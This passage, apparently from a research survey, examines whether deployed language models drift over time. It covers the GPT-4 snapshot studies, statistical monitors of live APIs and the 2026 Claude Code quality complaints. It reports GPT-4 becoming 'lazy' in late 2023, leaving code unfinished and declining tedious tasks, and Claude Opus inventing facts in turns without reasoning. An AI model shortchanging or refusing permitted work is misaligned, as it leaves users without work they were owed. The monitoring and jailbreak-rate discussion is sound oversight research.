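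The choice of composites could explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately excluded such easy cases. They used only numbers in the same range that are the product of two primes, both above 30. Only about one in twenty composites in the range meets this condition.

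March GPT-4 may have caught the numbers whose last digit shows they are composite and called nearly everything else prime. It would then have recognized about 67% of the composites in the first set and almost none in the second, which is close to what each team found. The examples in Chen and colleagues' paper also fit this explanation. The March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175 but missed 4323 after claiming that division by 3 leaves a remainder. This explanation is an inference from the published totals. Sorting the March answers by each number's smallest factor would test it, and the researchers have released all their prompts and responses.

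The teams also disagree about what counts as reasoning. For 19997, the output from March GPT-4 listed the primes up to 139, stated that none of them divides the number, and gave the correct answer, "prime". Chen and colleagues present this as sound reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a pretense, because the model never carried out the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right, since a model that outputs "no factors" without dividing will label every hard composite as prime, along with every actual prime.

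The happy-number task, which Chen and colleagues added in the revision, is harder to dismiss as guesswork. March GPT-4 scored 27.0% without the instruction to think step by step and 83.6% with it, far more than it could have scored by always giving the same answer. So the March version could do the task by writing out the steps, which the June version didn't do when given the same instruction. This doesn't show that June GPT-4 had lost the ability, because the researchers only compared prompts with and without one instruction, and a different wording might have brought the steps back. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the behavior had changed for certain prompts and that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability.

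Chen and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. In the revision, they balanced the prime test, cited Narayanan and Kapoor's similar findings about the models' one-sided guessing, and measured the code with and without the extra text. They changed their description of March GPT-4 from "very good" at identifying primes to "reasonable" at telling primes from composites. They also said they aimed only to show that substantial drift exists on simple tasks, not to provide a holistic assessment.

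They also added a new explanation, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. The evidence is mixed. The most striking result is a drop from 99.5% to 0.5% on requests to answer yes or no in square brackets. But the June version still used the brackets. It wrote "[Yes]" where the March version wrote "[yes]", and the grader counted the capital letter as a failure. As with the prime-number problem, a small change in behavior produced a large change in score.

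Other results are more convincing. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Its accuracy on three simple formatting instructions, given one at a time, changed by no more than 4 points, but it fell by 24 points when the model was asked to both remove quotation marks and add commas. On the multi-hop questions, the March version did poorly partly because it failed to follow a format. GPT-4 seems to have become worse at following some instructions and better at following others.

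The distinction between capability and behavior matters for safety claims because system cards include claims about both. A refusal rate describes behavior, and a round of fine-tuning can change it quickly. A judgment that a model lacks the skill to help with a serious attack is about capability, and on Narayanan and Kapoor's account it should survive such an update. Their argument assumes, however, that the company keeps the same underlying model. Capability may fall if the company serves a smaller distilled model or a heavily quantized one under the old name, and it may rise if the company substitutes a stronger model. It is also risky to infer a loss of capability from a change in behavior. GPT-4's lower response rate to the jailbreak in June, for example, doesn't show that the model had lost the knowledge needed to answer.

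Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction doesn't much help a developer whose product has stopped working. The model may still have the capability, but someone has to find the new prompt that elicits it. They also report that Zaharia confirmed he and his co-authors were not alleging deliberate degradation. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou called it "very difficult to say" whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

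The later versions of the paper all use the balanced test. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter version, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and the Harvard Data Science Review published the study in 2024 (Price, 2024). In August 2026, the software vendor Klu still cited the original figure, a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, without mentioning the all-prime test (Klu, 2026).

### Two snapshots and one alias

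Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time under separate names. The study shows that the June version differed from the March version, but it provides no evidence that either snapshot changed after its release. A developer who had pinned "gpt-4-0314" would not have seen these differences.

A developer who used the plain name "gpt-4" would have encountered all the changes at once. In *Function calling and other API updates* (June 13, 2023), OpenAI announced that the aliases "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" would move to the new June snapshots on June 27. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings new features to the API of GPT-4 and GPT-3* repeats the date from that announcement. In a note added on July 20, OpenAI described "gpt-4" as pointing to the latest version, so the switch had happened by then, and there is no sign that it was delayed.

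The update was not silent, because customers had two weeks' notice, the name of the new version and a way to stay on the old one. But OpenAI's announcement described more steerable models that could call functions in other software, and did not mention that GPT-4 would refuse more questions, decline most opinion surveys or wrap its code in extra marks. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become worse, but thought that the lack of release notes might matter more. The study also cannot show whether that spring's user complaints were justified, because they had begun by May, before OpenAI released the June snapshot.

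In the July note, OpenAI acknowledged that performance might get worse on some tasks even as most of its metrics improved, and gave this as the reason for letting customers pin a version. It also extended support for the March snapshots to at least June 13, 2024, nine months longer than planned, and promised that each pinned model was stable, meaning it would make no changes that affect the outputs. Testing that promise requires sending the same questions to the same model name repeatedly over time, which a comparison of two snapshots does not do.

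## Monitoring a live service for changes

To detect changes in a live service, some researchers rerun a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and watch the score. Others apply a statistical test to the outputs without checking whether the answers are right. The statistical tests can be far cheaper and more sensitive, but an alarm from one doesn't show whether the service got better, worse or less safe.

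### Repeating the same questions for months

Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, kept an early daily record. From March 5, 2023, they sent 1,000 questions three times a day to OpenAI's alias "gpt-3.5-turbo", and they had 207 days of answers when they submitted the paper. One of their scores was the share of words in the model's answers that also appeared in a reference answer. To compare two periods, they computed

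z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the mean daily score in a period, s its standard deviation and n the number of days. (The formula in the paper lacks the squares, but the published values fit this standard version.) If nothing has changed, z lies beyond ±2.58 only about 1% of the time. It was 17 for the step on March 24 and −142 for the step on June 28, when the mean score fell from 0.296 to 0.246. Between and after those dates, the scores barely moved. The second step came a day after the date on which OpenAI had said it would move the alias to its June snapshot, so daily benchmark runs can evidently date a large update quite precisely.

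A fixed snapshot should show no such steps. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, and graded all 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.63 and showed no significant trend, but they rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. These cycles explained about 20% of the variance and moved the expected score by up to 0.14 between peak and trough.

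Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may take shortcuts when their servers are busy, such as sending requests to quantized models. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and the study used only one problem. Someone who tests a model on a Tuesday morning and again on a Sunday night could still mistake a daily or weekly cycle in performance for an update, so a baseline should cover at least a full week.

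*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a large change in the same snapshot a few months later. A measure of how strongly the model's judgments shaped another AI agent's preferences averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation". The difference is too large to be chance, but a small change in output format that the test software could not read might also produce eight exact zeros. Publishing the raw answers from both months would help settle the question.

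Some behaviors can also change under a pinned identifier while others stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that used its reasoning mode in 59% of repeated runs in June and in all runs later. Over the same period, the model began to refuse two veterinary questions. The study also found that one component of the bias it measured fell by half, while a related component did not change.

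Change is less surprising behind a moving alias, but it can still overturn a safety result. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" from August and October 2025. The balance between harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behavior, such as pushing back, had completely reversed. Results from only two dates can't show when the change happened or whether it came in one step.

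More frequent runs can narrow down the date of a change, provided the change is larger than the noise. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark of about 100 short tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers. A complete run costs less than $50. The paper tested 16 models from August 17 to 31, 2026, most of them daily. Scores fluctuated enough to change the rankings, but no model showed a consistent trend.

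In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection. But at the model's average August accuracy of around 73%, a single run of 100 pass-or-fail tasks can have a standard error of up to 4 points. A slight dip on one day is therefore weak evidence, even with an announcement two days later.

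The inputs also have to stay identical from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed several chatbots for 25 days and found that their scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, probably because the researchers had changed the order of the items between days.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticizes several drift studies, including those by Tu and Kirgis and their colleagues, because none states how small a change it could have detected. Cost is another obstacle. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

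### Comparing two samples of outputs

Statistical change detection starts from the fact that a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. Let P be the distribution of the service's outputs yesterday and Q the distribution today. The tester collects a sample from each and decides between two hypotheses:

H₀: P = Q (no change)
H₁: P ≠ Q (change)

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The tester computes a test statistic, a number that grows with the difference between the samples. To find out how large it could get by chance, the tester can run a permutation test, which pools the samples, shuffles them into two random groups and recomputes the statistic, typically hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a statistic at least as large as the original one. If the tester reports a change whenever the p-value is below 0.05, about 5%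 of tests on an unchanged service will give a false alarm. The test's power is the share of real changes that it catches.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply this approach to complete passages of text. The tester sends the same set of prompts on both occasions, several times each. For any two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the method counts the positions at which both have the same token:

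k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The term in braces contributes 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. Pairs of answers to different prompts count as zero. The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two distributions:

MMD = (average k within yesterday's sample) + (average k within today's sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

Suppose two 50-token answers from the same day match at 30 positions on average, but an answer from yesterday and one from today match at only 24. The statistic is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If the service hadn't changed, answers would be as similar between days as within them, and the statistic would be close to zero.

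In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization and watermarking (adding a subtle statistical pattern to the text so that the provider can recognize it later). It was much weaker when only the precision of the weights changed, from 32-bit to 16-bit. The model's continuations of Wikipedia articles were also enough for the test to detect fine-tuning on computer code. Fine-tuning for one purpose evidently changes a model's output on other tasks, so a monitor doesn't need to guess what the provider changed.

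Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each one provider's service for one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run them to produce the reference sample. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Outsiders can't produce that reference for a closed model such as GPT-5. They can compare the service with an earlier sample of its output to test whether it has changed, but they can't test whether the earlier version was the one described in the system card.

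A dollar per audit is cheap for an occasional check, but hourly checks would cost thousands of dollars a year for each endpoint.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. They carry much more information than the token itself. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 80%, the model will usually still choose it, but its logprob immediately shows the change. Chauvin and colleagues use logprobs as follows:

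1. Send the single letter "x" as the prompt and request one token of output with its top logprobs, which number between 5 and 20 depending on the provider.
2. Repeat this N times in each of two periods. Logprobs fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so one reading per period is not enough.
3. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, give it the lowest logprob in that list.
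4. For each token i, compute its average logprob in the first period, ā₁ᵢ, and in the second, ā₂ᵢ.
5. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens observed:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

A permutation test then gives the p-value for S. A meaningless one-letter prompt can work because most changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or quantization, affect nearly all its weights.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. They compared their method with Model Equality Testing and with repeated runs of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a comparison involving an altered model gets a higher test statistic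 than one involving an unaltered model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so neither is clearly better on overall AUC, but they undoubtedly differ in cost. Log probability tracking was also better at detecting the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and changes the weights far less.

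The yearly costs are consistent with sending each prompt once an hour. At that rate, collecting two sets of ten samples to compare takes 20 hours, so 14 cents pays for hourly sampling but not for detecting a change within an hour.

### The field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months in 2025. With a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests would produce about 438 alarms a year on a single endpoint that never changed, so they replaced the p-value with a stricter rule. Every hour, they computed S from two adjacent windows of 24 samples and compared it with the mean and standard deviation of S over a moving window of 100 values. They reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above that mean and also greater than 1.0.

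The first condition avoids alarms from endpoints that are always noisy. The second filters out small shifts, and its threshold is high, because a change of 1 in a logprob multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7. The field study was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest and probably missed many minor changes. The two conditions are also only a rule of thumb, and their error rate is unknown because the study had no independent record of what the providers changed.

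They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, partly because they made up most of the sample. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure are counted as the closed-model providers, their endpoints had about 0.27 suspected changes each per year, and the other providers' endpoints had about 1.08. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't guarantee that hosting companies will serve it consistently.

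OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, although about six would be expected at the average rate. The researchers followed one of these endpoints, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", from June to December 2025, and their result agrees with the flat trend that Tschisgale and Wulff found. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not change those models, at least not by enough to trigger the rule.

Log probability tracking works only if the provider returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. OpenAI returns none for GPT-6 Astra, so this method, the cheapest, can't monitor its flagship model. Providers can also make each query more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

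### Detecting changes from the output alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for monitoring services cheaply without logprobs. B3IT looks for prompts, called border inputs, on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

Low temperatures make border inputs very sensitive to change. When only two tokens are in contention, with scores z₁ and z₂, the temperature formula from earlier gives the first a probability of

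p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

If the scores are equal, p is 50% at any temperature. An update that raises the first score by just 0.01 would raise p to 50.2% at T = 1, but to 99.995% at T = 0.001. The same update would be invisible on an ordinary prompt where one token was already far ahead. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes when there is a single top token, but grows without limit for almost any change when the top tokens are tied.

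The limited precision of computer arithmetic makes exact ties common enough in practice, although they should be extremely rare in theory. To find border inputs, the monitor sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose first output token varies. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. For later checks, it samples five border inputs three times each.

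The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample but not in the other. With only three new samples, that would be unreliable for a single prompt, because an unchanged model that picks between two tokens evenly will give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. In their experiments, the researchers therefore use the total variation distance, averaged over the prompts:

TV = ½ Σₜ |f₁(t) − f₂(t)|

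Here f₁(t) and f₂(t) are the fractions of the old and new samples that are token t. If the old samples were split evenly between two tokens and the new samples are all one of those two, TV is 0.5. If the old and new samples have no tokens in common, TV is 1.

On a larger version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly monitoring. The best version of Model Equality Testing needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for equally long. This rule filters out brief disturbances but misses any update the provider quickly reverses.

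The monitoring detected eight changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company disclosed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

B3IT needs border inputs, which the researchers found on 78% of 131 endpoints in a separate survey. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because it has to read the first tokens the model produces. It could fail on other reasoning models for the same reason, so it might not work on GPT-6 Astra even though it doesn't need logprobs.

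### What can set off an alarm

Some changes that trigger these tests are harmless. On one endpoint in the log probability study, the decoded tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

Hardware can also trigger an alarm. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends 800 short requests each time it samples a service. It converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes the energy distance between old answers X and new answers Y for each prompt:

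E = 2·avg‖X − Y‖ − avg‖X − X′‖ − avg‖Y − Y′‖

This works like MMD, except that it measures how far apart answers are rather than how similar they are. When the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, and nobody had reported a new model. Another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm nearly every time in November, which looks more like constant variation in its infrastructure than repeated updates. The same model was completely stable on the servers of its developer, Moonshot.

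To avoid false alarms, Leshin and colleagues accumulate evidence over time instead of judging each comparison separately. They convert the p-values into e-values, numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. If each new e-value meets that condition given everything observed so far, one can multiply them, and the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 when nothing has changed is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. Comparing every new sample with the same baseline makes the condition harder to meet, since an unusual baseline affects all later comparisons. In their tests, the monitor detected a new model or quantization at the next sample, but needed 18 samples to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the basic trade-off in monitoring is that a higher threshold gives fewer false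 alarms but longer delays.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change, and asking the provider may not help. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four companies about suspected changes in their log probability data. Two did not reply. The other two said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Verifying which weights are running would require the provider's cooperation, for example through hardware attestation.

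A change that matters for safety can also occur without triggering an alarm. If a provider loosens a separate classifier that blocks dangerous questions, the model's response to the letter "x" will probably stay the same. A test of the API may also be a poor guide to the chat application. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" as in ChatGPT. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing to check resellers of AI models, also warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

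A cheap monitor is probably best used as Chauvin and colleagues propose, to trigger a more thorough investigation. For a safety claim, that means rerunning the relevant evaluation soon after an alarm. An AUC or a p-value can't replace the evaluation, because a single step of fine-tuning may be easy to detect and have no effect on refusals.

### Regression tests before an update

Companies that build products on a model have a narrower problem than outside auditors. They need to know whether an update will break their own application, and they can test for that directly. Software engineers call this regression testing: rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change to check that everything still works. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a version for language models with three parts:

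- **Production contracts** state what the application requires, with measurable thresholds.
- **A test suite sorted by risk** measures each kind of failure separately, so that better results in one area can't hide worse results in another.
- **Compatibility gates** compare each result with its threshold and hold back the update for review if any of them fails.

For a coding assistant, the contract might require that 95% of database code passes its tests, that all structured output has the correct format, and that no generated code fails a security audit.

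Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models by hand, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login functions remained stable across versions, but structured output often broke. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. They also report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. This inference is weak because identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another.

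Three to five runs are also far too few for a strict safety threshold. A model that fails 45% of the time still passes five tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 runs without a failure. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition, and list the number of runs needed as an open question.

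A gate also works only if the customer can delay the update. Customers who have pinned a snapshot can keep using it while the tests run. Those who use "chat-latest" can detect a problem only after it has reached their users, and they need another model ready to take over in order to respond usefully.

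## User reports of degradation and what they can show

Most users never run a benchmark or a statistical test. When a model's answers seem shorter or sloppier than before, they complain on forums and social media. Their complaints also cover products that API monitors can't reach, such as chat applications and coding tools. But these users are comparing today's answers with what they expected, and either the model or their expectations may have changed. Three waves of complaints, two about GPT-4 in 2023 and one about Claude in 2026, left increasingly good evidence of which had changed.

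### GPT-4 in 2023

Complaints that GPT-4 was "getting dumber" had begun by May 2023 and grew over the summer. Users thought ChatGPT had become faster but less careful, and mostly offered individual conversations as evidence. In July, Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, denied on Twitter that the company had made GPT-4 dumber. He suggested that people notice more faults when they use a model more.

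A few days later, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published a comparison that supported complaints made after the "gpt-4" alias moved to the June snapshot, but not those from May. The May complaints remain unresolved because users had not saved a baseline from the spring and OpenAI did not publish one.

The second wave, in late 2023, was more specific. Users reported that GPT-4 had become "lazy", writing part of a program and telling them to fill in the rest, or declining tedious tasks it used to complete. On December 7, OpenAI acknowledged the feedback on its ChatGPT account and said that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the behavior was not intentional. In January 2024 it released a new snapshot, "gpt-4-0125-preview", which it said was meant to reduce laziness.

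OpenAI thereby accepted that the behavior was real, but it never published a cause. If its December statement was accurate, it did not update the model after November 11. But the November 11 update itself could have made the model lazier, with users taking a few weeks to agree on a name for the behavior, or OpenAI could have changed the system prompt.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, in which a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Before it acts, the model generates reasoning text, called thinking, and an effort setting influences how much it generates. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become careless with Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic had released in February. Fortune (2026) reported that some canceled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

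The best-documented complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that on April 2 she filed an issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" on GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports. TechRadar quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences.

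Press reports credit Laurenzo with the analysis in the issue, but the logs came from the programmer Ben Vanik, who had Claude generate the report from them. In his own copy, Ben Vanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls (commands such as reading or editing a file) from January 30 to April 1. The main measures all worsened:

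| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 | Mar 24 – Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of changes | 4.9% | not given | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
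| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Vanik also tried to measure how much the model was thinking. In early March, Claude Code began to hide the thinking text, and by March 12 his logs no longer contained any. But each block of thinking still came with a signature, a string of characters whose length had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the thinking across the 7,146 blocks where both were available. He used the signatures to estimate that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

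Vanik's explanation is that the model had less room to think and so took shortcuts, such as editing a file without reading it. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently in March than in early February, but much weaker evidence of why, because his work changed over the same weeks. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The percentages in his report imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third, so the baseline comes from far less work, probably of a different kind.

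The number of files read per edit also varied a lot before any of the suspected changes. It was 21.8 over the first three days of the logs (January 30 to February 1) and 6.3 in the following week. That drop is larger than the later one from 6.3 to 2.0, in both absolute and relative terms.

One of the most quoted figures comes from a script, called a stop hook, that Vanik wrote to search the model's messages for phrases such as "known limitation" and "should I continue?" and force the model to keep working when it found one. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But he wrote it in response to the trouble and added each phrase after a specific incident, so the count of zero before March 8 is weak evidence of a change unless he also ran the script on the older logs. The report's totals are also inconsistent, with the categories adding up to 149 and the daily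 counts to 176.

### What Anthropic denied and what it confirmed

On April 6, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered the issue and posted the same reply on Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the thinking changed only the display, not how much the model thought. But he acknowledged two other changes that would have affected how much it thought. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. On March 3, Anthropic had lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 to medium, which it considered the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users.

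Cherny's dates suggest another explanation for the decline in thinking measured in the logs. If Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking arrived on February 9, Vanik's baseline of 2,200 characters predates both and may come from an older model. Most of the decline would then reflect an announced change of model and thinking mode. The lower default effort can explain little of it, because the estimate had already fallen to 720 characters by late February.

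Vanik disputed Cherny's explanation in a reply on Hacker News. He wrote that for a month his sessions had run at about a tenth of their earlier thinking depth, even though he had set effort to maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. He alleged that Anthropic was secretly limiting thinking on subscription plans according to server load. If he used those settings throughout, neither of the changes Cherny named would explain his results.

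Thariq Shihipar, who also works on Claude Code, denied that Anthropic weakens its models to cope with peak load, according to Techzine. Vanik's logs are inconclusive. After March 8, the estimated thinking was longer during working hours on the US West Coast (589 characters) than in the evening and at night (485), the opposite of what many users had reported. Vanik pointed to low values at 5 pm and 7 pm, when internet use is heavy, and to much higher ones late at night. But the highest value, at 1 am, comes from only 13 blocks.

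The clearest piece of evidence came from a user who sent Anthropic the identifiers of five sessions. Cherny read the transcripts and confirmed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. The model had done no thinking in the turns where it made something up, including a version number and a list of software packages, and had been correct in the turns with deep reasoning. He concluded that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns, and said his team was investigating. Five sessions from an already dissatisfied user can't show how common this was, but they linked a complaint to a mechanism that outsiders could not have seen. The fault also matters for safety claims, since system cards report how often a model invents facts.

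Anthropic published its full account on April 23. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort of medium instead of high | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier thinking in any session that had once been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools; probably also usage limits that ran out too fast |
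| System prompt line asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers, unless the task needed more | April 16 to 20 | Worse code |

Claude Code announced the first change in a dialog box, so it was not silent. Anthropic dates the change to March 4, a day later than Cherny did. One user in the Hacker News thread still learned of it only after the quality had "nosedived", and said he lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic added several reminders of the effort setting, but most users kept the new default until the company reversed it.

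When a user returned to a session after an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old thinking once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it deleted the thinking again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Each deletion also prevented the servers from reusing stored results from the previous request, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the employees who tried to reproduce it.

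The system prompt line had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7. Even with pre-release testing and full access to the model, Anthropic had missed an effect on the product's main purpose. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

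Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the fault lay in the software around the models, not the models themselves. That is right for the period from March 4. Users had noticed a problem before Anthropic's own tests detected it, as in 2025, when the company traced complaints about Claude to bugs in its servers. This time, Anthropic said that its API and servers were unaffected and that it never intentionally degrades its models.

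Other parts of the complaint remain unconfirmed. Laurenzo had blamed the February updates, and Vanik's measures had been falling since the middle of that month, but none of the three changes began before March. Anthropic's account does not mention adaptive thinking, which Cherny had named as a cause weeks earlier. Only one of the three changes, the lower default effort, was active during the period Vanik labels "degraded", March 8 to 23, and he says he overrode it.

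Some users also reported the same decline in tools that Claude Code's settings do not affect. One person in the thread noticed it in GitHub Copilot, another company's coding assistant, and another noticed it in an independent tool called pi. Opus 4.6 may have had a problem that Anthropic did not describe, these users may have come to expect more, or reading about the decline may have led them to look for it.

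The size of the decline is also uncertain. The 3% drop is the only figure Anthropic gave for any of the changes. It is hard to reconcile with a tool that had become "unusable", but an average over many tasks can hide a severe failure in long sessions. Benchmark results that circulated as proof of a decline were little help because they came from different sets of tests. Techzine reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft found only slight differences in scores on the tests they had in common.

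### Do users become harder to please?

Welinder's suggestion that users themselves had changed went largely untested in 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested a version of it in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. Visitors vote that one answer is better, that the two are tied, or that both are bad, and learn which models wrote them only after voting.

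The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models that should not have changed, namely dated snapshots and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 106 models from May 2023 to August 2024. They then estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes changed within each pair:

share for pair p at time t = α_p + β × t

Here t is the number of months since May 1, 2023, and α_p is a separate starting level for each pair, so β can't rise merely because weaker models joined the site. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

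To interpret this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu assume that a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below a threshold:

"both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r

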